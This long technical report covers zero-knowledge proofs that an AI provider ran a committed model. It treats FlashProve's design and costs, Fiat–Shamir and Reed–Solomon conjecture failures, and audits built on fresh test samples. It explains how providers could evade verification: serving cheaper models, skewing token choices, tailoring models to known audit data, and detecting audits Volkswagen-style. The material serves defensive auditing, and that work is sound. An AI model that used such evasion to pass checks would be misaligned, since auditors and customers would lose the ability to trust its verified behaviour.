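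FlashProve therefore replaces the model with an integer version that uses tables for the non-linear functions. The prover records the inputs and outputs of every operation and proves that they satisfy a set of equations modulo the prime 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1. Suppose the toy credit model has to divide its score of 14 by 4 and round down before the next layer. The equation is

14 = 4q + r, with r between 0 and 3,

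and in ordinary whole numbers only q = 3 and r = 2 satisfy it. Without the limits on r, the prover could also use q = 0 and r = 14. Modulo a prime, q needs a limit as well. Modulo 23, for example, q = 15 and r = 0 also work, because 4·15 = 60 leaves 14. If q is at most 4, then 4q + r is at most 19 and cannot wrap round past 23, so only the correct answer remains. Every rounding therefore needs range checks on both numbers, which the prover can carry out by looking them up in tables of permitted values.

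Provers check such lookups in bulk. Sable uses a method called LogUp. If the prover looks up 1, 1 and 2 in a table that contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, it declares how often it used each row, and the verifier checks at a random X that

1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 2) = 2/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 2).

A forbidden value such as 14 would add 1/(X − 14) to the left side, and nothing on the right could match it. But a prover could get around this by looking up 14 exactly p times, where p is the prime, because the added terms would sum to p/(X − 14), which is zero modulo p. Sable's prime is only about 2³¹, and a text of 16,384 tokens needs some 700 billion lookups, over 300 times that number. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰. FlashProve's prime is about nine billion times larger than Sable's, so no realistic number of lookups would reach it.

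### Checking a matrix product

Most of the equations describe matrix products. A verifier that recomputed these products would need the weights and would have to repeat the model's computation. Proof systems usually avoid this with sumcheck, in a form that Thaler published in 2013.

Give the toy model a second score, with weights 1 and 5, and run it on two applicants with features (4, 1) and (1, 1). The provider claims these results:

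| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 14 | 9 |
| Second applicant | 5 | 6 |

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. It uses the 2 to mix the applicants, taking (1 − 2) times the first and 2 times the second. The features become −(4, 1) + 2·(1, 1) = (−2, 1), and the scores become −(14, 9) + 2·(5, 6) = (−4, 3). It uses the 3 to mix the two kinds of score in the same way, with multipliers −2 and 3. The scores shrink to (−2)·(−4) + 3·3 = 17, and the weights to −2·(3, 2) + 3·(1, 5) = (−3, 11). If all four scores are right, then

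17 = (−2)·(−3) + 1·11,

which is true. If the provider had claimed 15 in place of 14, the left side would be 19.

The verifier has replaced four claims with one. Multiplying two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications, while mixing takes about 16 million per matrix. In a real proof, the weights are secret, so the verifier cannot mix them. Instead, sumcheck reduces the remaining sum to a claim about the weights at one random point, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

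If the verifier picks its random numbers from a set of size N, a false product passes the check with probability at most 2/N. With N equal to FlashProve's prime, this would be about 2⁻⁶³, which is too high for the system's target of 128-bit security. Solberg notes that provers that use small primes draw the random numbers from a larger number system built from the prime.

### A commitment made of hashes

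zkLLMPoT checks its last claim with Pedersen commitments. FlashProve commits with Reed–Solomon codes and a hash function, BLAKE2b. The toy weights 3 and 2 lie on the line W(t) = 3 − t, and a Reed–Solomon code extends the line to more points. For t from 0 to 7, this gives

3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4.

Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so a provider that changed a single weight would have to change at least seven of the eight entries. The provider then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This is the root of a Merkle tree, and the provider publishes it. To reveal one entry, it supplies the entry and the three other hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root. If the provider had secretly used another line, a random entry would expose it with probability at least 7/8. (A cheat could also commit to a list that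 lies on no line at all, so the verifier needs a further test that the list is close to one.)

Every such check reveals an entry, and two entries are enough to work out the line. The standard remedy is to use a longer polynomial with random coefficients and never reveal the points that hold the weights. The other entries then carry no information about the weights until verifiers have seen more of them than there are random coefficients. A limit of this kind would explain why one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests. At the measured speed, a single GPU would take nearly five years to reach that limit, but a thousand would take less than two days. Sable's commitment has no such protection. Solberg calculates that it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, and intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

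FlashProve's soundness is computational, because a provider that could find two inputs with the same BLAKE2b hash could open the root to different weights. The proof also uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, so the usual security proofs rely on the random oracle model. The construction does not depend on discrete logarithms, so Shor's algorithm does not break it, though it would break zkLLMPoT and NanoZK. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the system as secure against quantum computers.

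The zero knowledge is not perfect in the technical sense, because nobody can prove that a BLAKE2b hash hides its input as completely as a Pedersen commitment does. The provider therefore relies on the hash function for secrecy, just as the auditor relies on it for soundness. Subject to that reliance, the proof hides the weights and all the intermediate numbers, but not the architecture.

### Proving only the experts that ran

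Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that many of its layers contain alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component, the router, chooses among them for each token. Each of these layers has 128 experts, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese press summary of the technical report. The router picks one, and another expert also runs for every token.

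A token therefore passes through only 16.15 billion parameters, about 4 per cent of the total. FlashProve records and proves only the calculations of the experts that ran, so its work grows with the number of active parameters. Including every expert in the proof would take roughly 25 times as much work.

The proof must also cover the router's choice of expert. Otherwise, a provider could send every token to whichever expert suited it and still prove that the calculations were done correctly. FlashProve checks that the router chose the right expert without revealing which one, because the pattern of choices would reveal information about the hidden numbers.

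The unused experts still take up memory. The provider has to commit to all the weights and keep about 232 gigabytes of them in the computer's main memory. The GPU loads them one segment at a time, so a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can run the prover.

### What a proof costs

The main test ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores and used a publicly available version of Maverick with weights rounded to four bits. Each request had a window of 1,024 tokens, the most that FlashProve can handle. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives most of the following figures:

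| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per commitment | about 39 minutes |
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking a proof on 24 CPU threads | about 17 seconds |
| Checking a proof on one thread | about 21 seconds |
| One-time download for each client | about 6.5 megabytes |

The speed depends on proving 24 requests together, which took about 223 seconds. One request alone took about 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens per second. The two timings fit a fixed time of about 51 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request, so larger batches add little speed. With 64 requests, the speed rose only to 123 tokens per second, and Anthropic considers that batch size unreliable on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

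For comparison, the team ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, and about 94 times as much when vLLM ran at its heaviest tested load. These ratios count only vLLM's prefill, the stage in which a model processes a whole text in parallel. Generating a reply one token at a time uses more GPU time per token, so the ratio for a complete response should be lower. A customer would still wait too long for a proof, so FlashProve delivers the response first and proves it later from a stored record. The customer might therefore act on a malicious reply before the proof exposes it.

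An earlier open-source system, VerInf, proved a forward pass of the same model. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, and the proof was 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's. The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and tasks differ too much.

*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, also aims to catch providers that substitute smaller models, and proves GPT-2 inference in about 22 seconds on a CPU. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and Maverick uses about 130 times as many for every token. Solberg's own system proves 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Per active parameter and token, it is about as fast as FlashProve, but Sable's proof is not zero-knowledge.

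### Which tokens the proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof shows that the committed model gave the highest score to a single token, the one that follows the text in the window. Everything before that token counts as input, including any earlier part of the reply. A provider could therefore generate the first 299 tokens of a reply with a cheaper model and still obtain a valid proof for the 300th. Covering the whole reply this way would take 300 proofs.

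The figure of 110 tokens per second includes all the tokens in the window. The same test verified 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply. A forward pass over a complete text gives the model's scores at every position, so most of the work is already done, and the team measured no difference in proving time. The speed was 39.1 tokens per second, counting only the checked reply tokens. The test for each token is looser than requiring it to be the model's top choice.

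Most services draw the next token at random, with likelier tokens having a better chance, and FlashProve does not check this draw. A provider that used the optional setting could therefore choose among the tokens that pass, for example to favour a product, and still produce a valid proof. It could also cut a reply short, because the shortened reply would still verify. Sable closes both gaps. Its random draws come from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the client, and its proof covers the rule for when to stop.

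### The integer model and the model customers use

A FlashProve proof covers the integer version of the model, but a provider would normally serve a floating-point version. Solberg reports that on two sets of text, the integer version's top choice differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. Even at the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, a ten-token reply from the 16-bit model would match the integer version throughout only about half the time. An honest provider that served the 16-bit model could not prove long replies under the strict test. It would have to serve the integer version or accept the looser test.

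In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal by an independent researcher, Song (2026) argues that this mismatch also threatens secrecy. Whether the two versions agree on a prompt depends on hidden numbers inside the model. If the provider sometimes fails to produce a proof, a client can send many prompts and note which ones fail. Each failure reveals something about the hidden numbers, even though every proof the client receives is zero-knowledge. Song shows that any failure rate above zero gives the client a usable signal after enough queries. A provider would avoid these failures by serving the integer version directly.

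Song's own design leaves the floating-point model unchanged and checks random samples of the calculation, allowing for some rounding error. If at least half of the work, measured by computation, is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a cheat that tried 2⁶⁴ first messages would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. However, a provider can skip just under half of the work on every response without violating the default rule. The largest model for which Song reports a complete proof at this scale of sampling has 0.6 billion parameters. That proof took 450 seconds of GPU time in a lighter setting with 153 samples. Constructing a simulator to establish zero knowledge for this version of the prover is still an open problem.

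### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step. The Lean proofs establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

The team also wrote two programs for checking FlashProve's proofs. One, written in Lean, is slow, but a theorem shows that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness result. The other, written in C++, is fast enough for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, though nobody has proved that they always will. An auditor who doubted an important result could run the Lean program as well.

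The prover has not been formally verified, which matters more to the provider than to the auditor. A mistake in the prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal the weights, for instance if the prover uses the same random numbers twice. The zero-knowledge theorem applies only if the program follows the protocol.

Someone must also check that the Lean theorems mean what readers think they mean. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. People have to compare them by hand, and the team supplies an interactive tool to help. For example, a Lean theorem could correctly state that an accepted token is the integer model's top-ranked token without showing how closely the integer model resembles the one customers know.

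Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, advises running certain tests on AI-generated Lean code before drawing conclusions from it. Rahul Dalal, a member of the FlashProve team, had already used Claude to formalise the theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal judged the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for thorough peer review.

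### What a valid proof establishes

A valid FlashProve proof ties the checked tokens to the committed weights, but it does not show which machine first produced those tokens. A provider could draft a reply with a cheaper model and then run the committed model over the text. If every token passed the strict test, this would do no harm, because the committed model would have written the same reply.

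The commitment also identifies a model without showing whether it is any good. An outside evaluator could test a model and require proofs that the answers came from the model behind a particular commitment. A regulator could then approve that commitment, and customers could check that later responses came from the approved model. Evidence of the model's safety would come from the evaluation, and a response from an approved model can still be false or harmful.

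Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check that a company is using its chips to serve models when the law forbids it to train stronger ones. The proofs would show that the company did the work it declared, but the company could still be training another model at the same time.

Anthropic also suggests that a company could prove, before releasing a software patch, that a particular model had used at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in it and had found none. At 110 tokens per second, proving a million tokens would take one H100 about two and a half hours. The patch might still contain a vulnerability that the model had missed.

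## When false statements can be proved: Fiat–Shamir and the Reed–Solomon conjectures

Like many other proof systems, FlashProve takes its challenges from a hash function instead of a live auditor, and it relies on a test that a committed list is close to a Reed–Solomon code. Theorems only partly justify these two steps. For the rest, designers relied on two assumptions that seemed safe. In 2025, cryptographers showed that both assumptions are false in their general form. How much this matters to an auditor depends on who wrote the program being proved and how the designer chose a few parameters.

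### A program that contains the hash

The security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform rely on a random oracle, which no program can contain because it has no short description. Real systems replace the oracle with a hash function, whose code is short enough for any program to include. Since modern systems can prove almost any computation, a prover may present a program that evaluates the same hash function that generates the challenges. The security proofs do not cover this case because it cannot arise with a random oracle.

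The earlier counterexamples were protocols that cryptographers had designed to fail, and practitioners mostly disregarded them. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found a failure in GKR, a standard protocol that proves a layered computation with a sumcheck at each layer, much as zkLLMPoT does. For every choice of hash function, they constructed a program for which a prover can produce an acceptable proof of a false output. The program computes the hash as part of its work, so its behaviour can depend on the challenge the verifier will use. This would not work in a live exchange, because the verifier picks its challenges only after the prover has committed to its calculation.

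They also showed that any program has another version that gives the same output on every input but lets the prover "prove" any output it chooses. An auditor could not tell the two versions apart by comparing their outputs. The security of the proof therefore depends on how the program is written as well as what it computes.

The danger is greatest where the prover supplies the program. An auditor who receives a compiled circuit from the provider and checks only that it behaves like the declared model has no protection against a twin. The circuit for an ordinary neural network consists of matrix products and table lookups and does not need a hash, but audit relations often contain one. ZkAudit's relation hashes the weights to tie them to the commitment, although a designer can use a different hash function for the challenges. Recursive proofs compress many proofs into one by certifying that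 a verifier accepted them all. They do not have this option, because checking a Fiat–Shamir proof means computing its hash, so the program must include that hash function.

The simplest defence is for the auditor to compile its own circuit from an agreed description of the model. A designer can also choose a challenge hash that takes more sequential steps than any program the system accepts, but this does not help with recursion. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat–Shamir Transformation*, add a proof of work, a puzzle that takes the prover some computation to solve, and show that the modified transformation withstands attacks of this type in an idealised model. An auditor who can stay online can avoid the problem by sending live challenges.

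Many cryptographers still see little practical danger. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov write in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* that protocols obtained with the transform "are believed to be secure in practice". The known attack needs a program built for it, and nobody has shown how to use it against a program that an honest party wrote and fixed in advance. However, cryptographers can prove security without a random oracle only for some restricted types of protocol. As Ciobotaru and colleagues acknowledge, no general proof derives it from a well-studied hard problem.

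### Testing that a list is close to a polynomial

FlashProve's commitment turned the toy weights into eight entries on a line. The auditor has to detect a list whose entries don't all lie on one line, while reading only a few of them. A small sample will almost certainly miss one wrong entry in a million, so the test checks only that most entries lie on a single line, or in a real system, on a single polynomial of limited degree.

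The best-known test, FRI, shortens the polynomial step by step. Suppose the committed list holds the values of

P(t) = 1 + 2t + 3t² + 4t³.

Separating the even and odd powers gives two lines, A(s) = 1 + 3s and B(s) = 2 + 4s, with P(t) = A(t²) + t·B(t²). The auditor sends a random challenge, say 5, and the prover commits to the values of A + 5B, which is 11 + 23s. This new polynomial has half as many coefficients, and its list of values is half as long. The parties repeat this until the polynomial is short enough for the prover to send in full.

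To check that the prover combined the lines honestly, the auditor opens the first list at a random pair of opposite points, such as P(1) = 10 and P(−1) = −2. Half the sum is A(1) = 4 and half the difference is B(1) = 6. The new list must therefore contain 4 + 5·6 = 34 at s = 1, and it does, since 11 + 23 = 34.

Each step combines two lists into one, and errors in the two may cancel. If A's list is wrong by −10 at some position and B's is wrong by 2, the combined entry is right for the challenge 5 and wrong for every other challenge. A cheat can arrange a different cancellation at each position, so that many challenges each repair one entry. A proximity gap limits this trick. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes it, roughly, as a guarantee that if enough of the combinations are close to the code, then both original lists are close too.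 A designer needs to know that only a few challenges can make bad lists look good.

The guarantee depends on what counts as close. In the eight-entry list, two entries determine the line, so the code has a rate ρ of 2/8, or 1/4. Every list agrees with some line at two of its eight entries, since a line passes through any two points. Agreement of 1/4 is therefore no evidence that a list is close to a line, and coding theorists call this limit capacity. If the required agreement is five entries out of eight, at most one line can fit. The Johnson radius lies between these limits, at an agreement of √ρ, which here is 1/2. Several polynomials may agree with a list at slightly more than that fraction of its entries, but never very many.

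If a list agrees with its nearest polynomial on a fraction a of its entries, then t random openings all miss the errors with probability aᵗ. At rate 1/4, the number of openings needed to push this below 2⁻¹²⁸ is:

| Where the designer sets the limit | Agreement | Openings |
|---|---|---|
| Only one polynomial fits, (1 + ρ)/2 | 5/8 | 189 |
| Johnson radius, √ρ | 1/2 | 128 |
| Capacity, ρ | 1/4 | 64 |

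Every opening adds entries and Merkle hashes to the proof, so designers wanted to set the limit as close to capacity as possible. The theorems went only as far as the Johnson radius, but many projects assumed that the region beyond it was safe, according to *Proximity Gaps*, an explainer by the security firm zkSecurity.

### The conjectures fail, and partly return

In November 2025, six papers on the subject appeared within a week, and according to zkSecurity, three of them disproved the assumption. One of the three, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), refuted three conjectures behind FRI and its successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. Under all three conjectures, good behaviour would extend right up to capacity. The paper proposed slightly weaker versions that stop at a stricter bound.

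They also proved that a proximity gap with few enough exceptional challenges would imply a result about list decoding, the problem of finding every polynomial that fits a corrupted list reasonably well. In about three decades, nobody had found a general method for list decoding these codes beyond the Johnson radius. Proving the repaired conjectures would therefore require solving this older problem.

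Ben-Sasson and colleagues strengthened the part that remained by showing that, for a list of length n, the number of exceptional challenges up to the Johnson radius grows at most in proportion to n. The earlier bound grew with n². For a list of a million entries, this improves the guarantee by about 20 bits. They also found codes for which the number grows almost as fast as n² at or beyond the Johnson radius.

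In April 2026, Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck gave a simpler counterexample in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*. Like many deployed systems, it uses prime numbers and evenly structured evaluation points. At a distance from capacity proportional to 1/log n, they built a pair of lists that are not both close to the code, yet the number of exceptional challenges is exponential in the inverse of that distance.

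The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had meanwhile announced the Proximity Prize, nominally a million dollars, for settling what is true. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the problems. On 20 August 2026, the foundation also opened better.codes, a public contest in which participants use their own AI agents to improve a bound for one specific code, and Lean checks every submission (Ethereum Foundation, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*, 2026).

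One participant, under the name nasqret, used a new method to prove a bound for a list of 262,144 entries with only about ten more errors than the Johnson radius allows. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues started from this submission and, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the list-decoding problem over prime fields at any fixed distance from capacity (*Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, 2026). Jeronimo then extended the method to proximity gaps (*Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, 2026). Both papers date from September. In October, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi published a shorter account of the two proofs (*Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, 2026).

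These theorems are consistent with the counterexamples. Jeronimo fixes the distance from capacity, say at one hundredth, and then proves that the gap holds for all sufficiently long lists, whereas Krachun and colleagues let that distance shrink as the list grows. The original conjectures covered both cases, so they were false, but most of the region that designers wanted to use is sound for sufficiently long lists.

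Designers cannot yet use this result to set parameters. Jeronimo bounds the number of exceptional challenges by n to the power C, where C depends on the distance from capacity, but does not claim that C is practical. With a million entries and C equal to 7, for example, the bound would allow about 2¹⁴⁰ exceptional challenges, so it would guarantee nothing for a system that draws its challenges from 2¹²⁸ values. Jeronimo adds that the theorem does not determine the largest safe radius, which is also part of the prize question.

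The new theorems also need a number system built on a large prime, such as FlashProve's. Some fast systems instead use binary fields, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* that Dao, Kominers, Thaler and Zheng have ruled out any general guarantee of this kind for binary fields beyond the Johnson radius.

### The cost in bits and bytes

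A designer who trusted the conjecture up to capacity would count two bits of security per opening at rate 1/4, and so choose 64 openings for 128-bit security. If the designer may rely only on the Johnson radius, each opening is worth one bit, and the auditor can be sure of only 64 bits, although no known attack would forge the proof in 2⁶⁴ attempts.

Restoring 128 bits of proved security takes 128 openings. zkSecurity estimates that moving into the proved region doubles the size of a proof and the time to check it but hardly changes the prover's work. Moving only to the nearest parameters that nobody has refuted adds at most 2 to 3 per cent overhead, but security then still relies on a conjecture.

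Having the auditor open more entries does not reduce the risk that a random challenge is exceptional. With a million entries and 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, the standard bound on this risk is 2²⁰/2¹²⁸, or 2⁻¹⁰⁸, so the system falls 20 bits short of its 128-bit target. Chiesa and colleagues put the usual loss at 20 to 30 bits. Designers compensate with a larger number system or with "grinding", which slows down repeated cheating attempts by making the prover solve a small puzzle before each challenge.

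Chiesa and colleagues propose a remedy with less overhead. The usual test combines two lists as f + z·g, with the same z at every position. They replace z with α + βx, where α and β are random and x is the position. Because the multiplier varies along the list, a cheating prover has more trouble making errors cancel at many positions. The bound in the same example, taken slightly above the Johnson agreement, falls to about 2⁻¹²². In a small demonstration protocol, the change let them use a smaller number system and cut the prover's response from 80 to 68 kilobytes.

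The Ethereum Foundation acknowledges that deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security and fully reach it only if the conjectures hold. It now wants developers to count proved bits. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports an interim target of 100 bits, then 128 by the end of 2026 with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes. An AI auditor has reason to ask providers for proved bits too, since "128-bit security" in their documentation could mean either proved or conjectured security.

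### What the auditor has to assume

Soundness rests on several assumptions at once, and a failure of any one of them can be enough for a forgery. They differ between systems based on discrete logarithms and systems based on hashes:

| Assumption about | ZkAudit and zkLLMPoT | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Discrete logarithms | Collisions in the hash function |
| Hash function | Gives unpredictable challenges, if no auditor is online | Gives unpredictable challenges |
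| Parameters | Large enough numbers for the length of the proof | The same, plus enough openings for a proved proximity gap |
| Setup | ZkAudit: nobody kept the secret behind the public list; zkLLMPoT: nobody knows how its base numbers are related | No secret |
| Verifier code | Carries out every check correctly | Carries out every check correctly |

The first row needs some qualification. The public list in the tested version of ZkAudit belongs to a commitment scheme called KZG. KZG is secure only if nobody can find the secret number from all the published powers, which is a stronger assumption than the ordinary difficulty of discrete logarithms. The proof by Ciobotaru and colleagues also assumes that an attacker can produce new group elements only by combining those it has received. Quantum computers threaten the first row when the hard problem is discrete logarithms, but a system with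 perfect soundness needs no hard problem.

The secret behind ZkAudit's list stays safe if at least one honest participant destroyed their share of it. But a failed setup is hard to detect, because the list would look exactly the same if all the participants had colluded.

The last row failed in the "Last Challenge" flaw, which Ciobotaru and colleagues published in 2026. A verifier written for the blockchain network Linea left two of the prover's messages out of its final hash, so a prover could have forged a proof of any statement until the maintainers fixed the code in October 2023.

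### How bounded is a large AI developer?

Computational soundness holds against a prover with limited computing power. AI developers own some of the largest collections of processors in the world, so the limit needs a number. Suppose a developer used a million GPUs to search for a lucky first message, and each tried ten billion hashes a second:

| Security | Time to make the attempts |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | about half an hour |
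| 80 bits | about 4 years |
| 100 bits | about 4 million years |
| 128 bits | about a million billion years |

These times are probably underestimates, since a real attempt would usually take more than one hash. Even so, 64 bits would be too few against such a prover, while 100 would be ample if computing power were the only concern. With live challenges, even 40 bits would be enough, because a cheating prover could not hide its failed attempts.

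Live challenges give less protection against a better algorithm. Researchers believe a problem is hard because many people have looked for a fast solution and published none. That is little evidence about what a developer may have found privately with models it has not released. The position can also change quickly. Within about six weeks of the contest's launch, AI tools helped settle a question about Reed–Solomon codes that had been open for decades. Harsha and colleagues, specialists in the field, say they needed several long conversations with Claude to understand the proofs.

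That discovery helped auditors, and its authors published it. A developer that learned to compute discrete logarithms quickly could instead keep the method secret, and its forged proofs would pass every check. In *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (December 2026), Baird reported that security agencies were warning of new cryptographic breakthroughs. Cheating in an audit would be an unlikely first use for such a method, since it would also break much of the encryption on the internet, but the auditor cannot rule it out.

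For an important enough claim, the auditor could ask for two proofs about the same model, one based on discrete logarithms and the other on hashes. To forge both, the developer would need a separate breakthrough for each, or a flaw that the two systems share. The developer would also have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, and would have to do the work of proving twice.

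## When a valid proof certifies too little: test data and rounding

Even if the cryptography holds, a proof establishes only the statement in its relation. An auditor checking a model's accuracy wants to know how it will perform in use, but many published schemes prove its accuracy only on one fixed set of test cases. A provider that sees those cases before committing to a model can tailor the model to them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a provider could prove an accuracy of over 99 per cent on the audit data with a model that was right on less than 30 per cent of fresh cases from the same source. The proof would be valid because the committed model does reach that accuracy on the audit data. A further proof that the provider trained the model correctly, as in ZkAudit, would not expose the problem.

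Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable to cheating that exploits the test data. In three of the six, the provider supplies the data that decides the audit. The other three can prove accuracy on a public dataset, which a provider could study in advance. Among the three schemes without this weakness, one by Kang and colleagues makes the provider commit to its model before the client reveals the test set, and both sides put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. The other two, FairProof and OATH, check the cases that customers submit while the model is in use. Luck and colleagues object that the six vulnerable schemes guarantee less than an audit needs, though they do not consider the cryptography broken.

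### From one dataset to all future cases

Let h be the model, S a set of test cases, and D the distribution of cases in use, meaning which cases occur and how often. For an accuracy audit with an error limit t, there are two properties to tell apart:

f(h, S) = 1 if h is wrong on at most a fraction t of the cases in S

F(h) = 1 if h is wrong with probability at most t on a random case from D

The auditor wants F, but a proof can only check f, since no circuit can run through every future case. Luck and colleagues therefore define a secure certification by what it guarantees about F. The commitment to the model must be binding, as before, and the protocol must have three further properties:

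- **Completeness:** a provider whose model has property F passes, except with a small probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it has property F.
- **Relaxed knowledge soundness:** if a provider passes, an extractor can recover from it a committed model with a slightly weaker property than F, again except with a small probability.

The last requirement has to be weaker because a finite sample cannot separate a model just inside the limit from one just outside it.

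The protocol that meets this definition has three steps:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n fresh cases at random from D and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model satisfies f on those cases.

The order matters because the sample must be independent of the model, and the provider can no longer change the model by the time it sees the cases. If the cases come from the same source as customers' cases, the model also has no way to detect the audit, unlike Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests. zkLLMPoT already uses this order, although it proves only a score on the chosen text.

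To show that the protocol is sound, Luck and colleagues let the extractor recover a model from the provider's proof, then rewind the provider, send it a second random sample, and recover a model again. If the two models differ, the provider has opened one commitment in two ways, which the commitment's binding property rules out. If they are the same, the model was already fixed when the second sample was drawn, so a bad model could pass only if the sample happened to favor it. The provider's chance of cheating successfully is therefore at most the error of the proof system plus the chance of drawing such a sample.

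### How many fresh cases an auditor needs

Suppose the auditor accepts a model that is wrong on at most 5 per cent of the sample, and the provider's model is really wrong 10 per cent of the time. With 20 cases, the model passes if it makes no mistakes or one. The probability is

0.9²⁰ + 20·0.1·0.9¹⁹ = 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.39,

so a model with twice the permitted error passes about two times in five.

For larger samples, Hoeffding's inequality, which ZkAudit uses to price its censorship audits, gives a simple bound. The observed error rate falls short of the true rate by δ or more with probability at most exp(−2nδ²). Here δ is 0.05, so the bad model passes with probability at most

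exp(−0.005n).

For 1,000 cases this is 0.7 per cent. The proof system may add an error of about 2⁻¹²⁸, so nearly all of the auditor's remaining risk comes from sampling. The auditor would need about 17,745 cases to reduce the sampling error to 2⁻¹²⁸.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when error rates are this low. Chernoff's tighter bound limits the chance of passing to at most one in 18 million with 1,000 cases, and to 2⁻¹²⁸ with about 5,300.

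Few audits need a sampling error that small. Cryptographers aim for 2⁻¹²⁸ because a cheat can make an enormous number of attempts in private, whereas a provider facing a live auditor gets one sample per commitment. An auditor who lets providers try again after a failure should divide the acceptable risk by the number of attempts. If a hash of the commitment, rather than a live auditor, selects the cases from a public register, the provider can retry in private by changing only the random part of the commitment, as with any Fiat–Shamir challenge. Even a sampling error of one in a billion would then be too high, because the provider could keep trying until a favourable sample came up.

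Proving more cases also takes longer. At FlashProve's measured speed, one GPU would take about 2.6 hours to prove 1,000 cases of one request each, and about 46 hours to prove 17,745.

The auditor also has to treat honest providers fairly. A model whose true error is exactly 5 per cent would exceed a 5 per cent limit in nearly half of all samples. Luck and colleagues therefore let the observed error exceed the limit t by a margin δ, and guarantee only that the true error of an accepted model is at most t + 2δ. Their bound is 2·exp(−2nδ²), with the extra factor of 2 because it covers deviations in both directions. For a limit of 5 per cent, two of the possible choices are:

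| Fresh cases | Margin δ | Highest observed error that passes | True error guaranteed after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | 7% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 6% | 7% |

In both rows, a model within the 5 per cent limit has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, and a model above the guaranteed level has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of passing. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. If a model within the limit fails by chance, the auditor also learns something about it, so the protocol is strictly zero-knowledge only if the chance of such a failure is negligible.

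Fairness audits can need far more data. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives a favourable result to two groups. The bound becomes 4·exp(−2mδ²), where m is the number of people in the smaller group. For a risk of 0.1 per cent and a δ of two percentage points, m must be about 10,400. If the smaller group makes up 2 per cent of applicants, the auditor would need a random sample of some 520,000 applicants, unless each group were sampled separately. Even then, the guarantee is only that the gap between the groups is at most eight percentage points above the limit.

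### What fresh samples leave open

Once the auditor has sent the sample, the provider knows it, so the auditor cannot reuse it to test that provider's next model. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data for each audit, checking customers' queries continuously, or using multi-party computation to hide the test cases from the provider. All of these add work. Collecting labelled data is especially slow when the right answer takes years to appear, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

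The guarantee also depends on drawing the sample from the right distribution. If a bank's applicants change after the audit, or the auditor's cases come from another country, the calculation doesn't apply to the bank's new customers.

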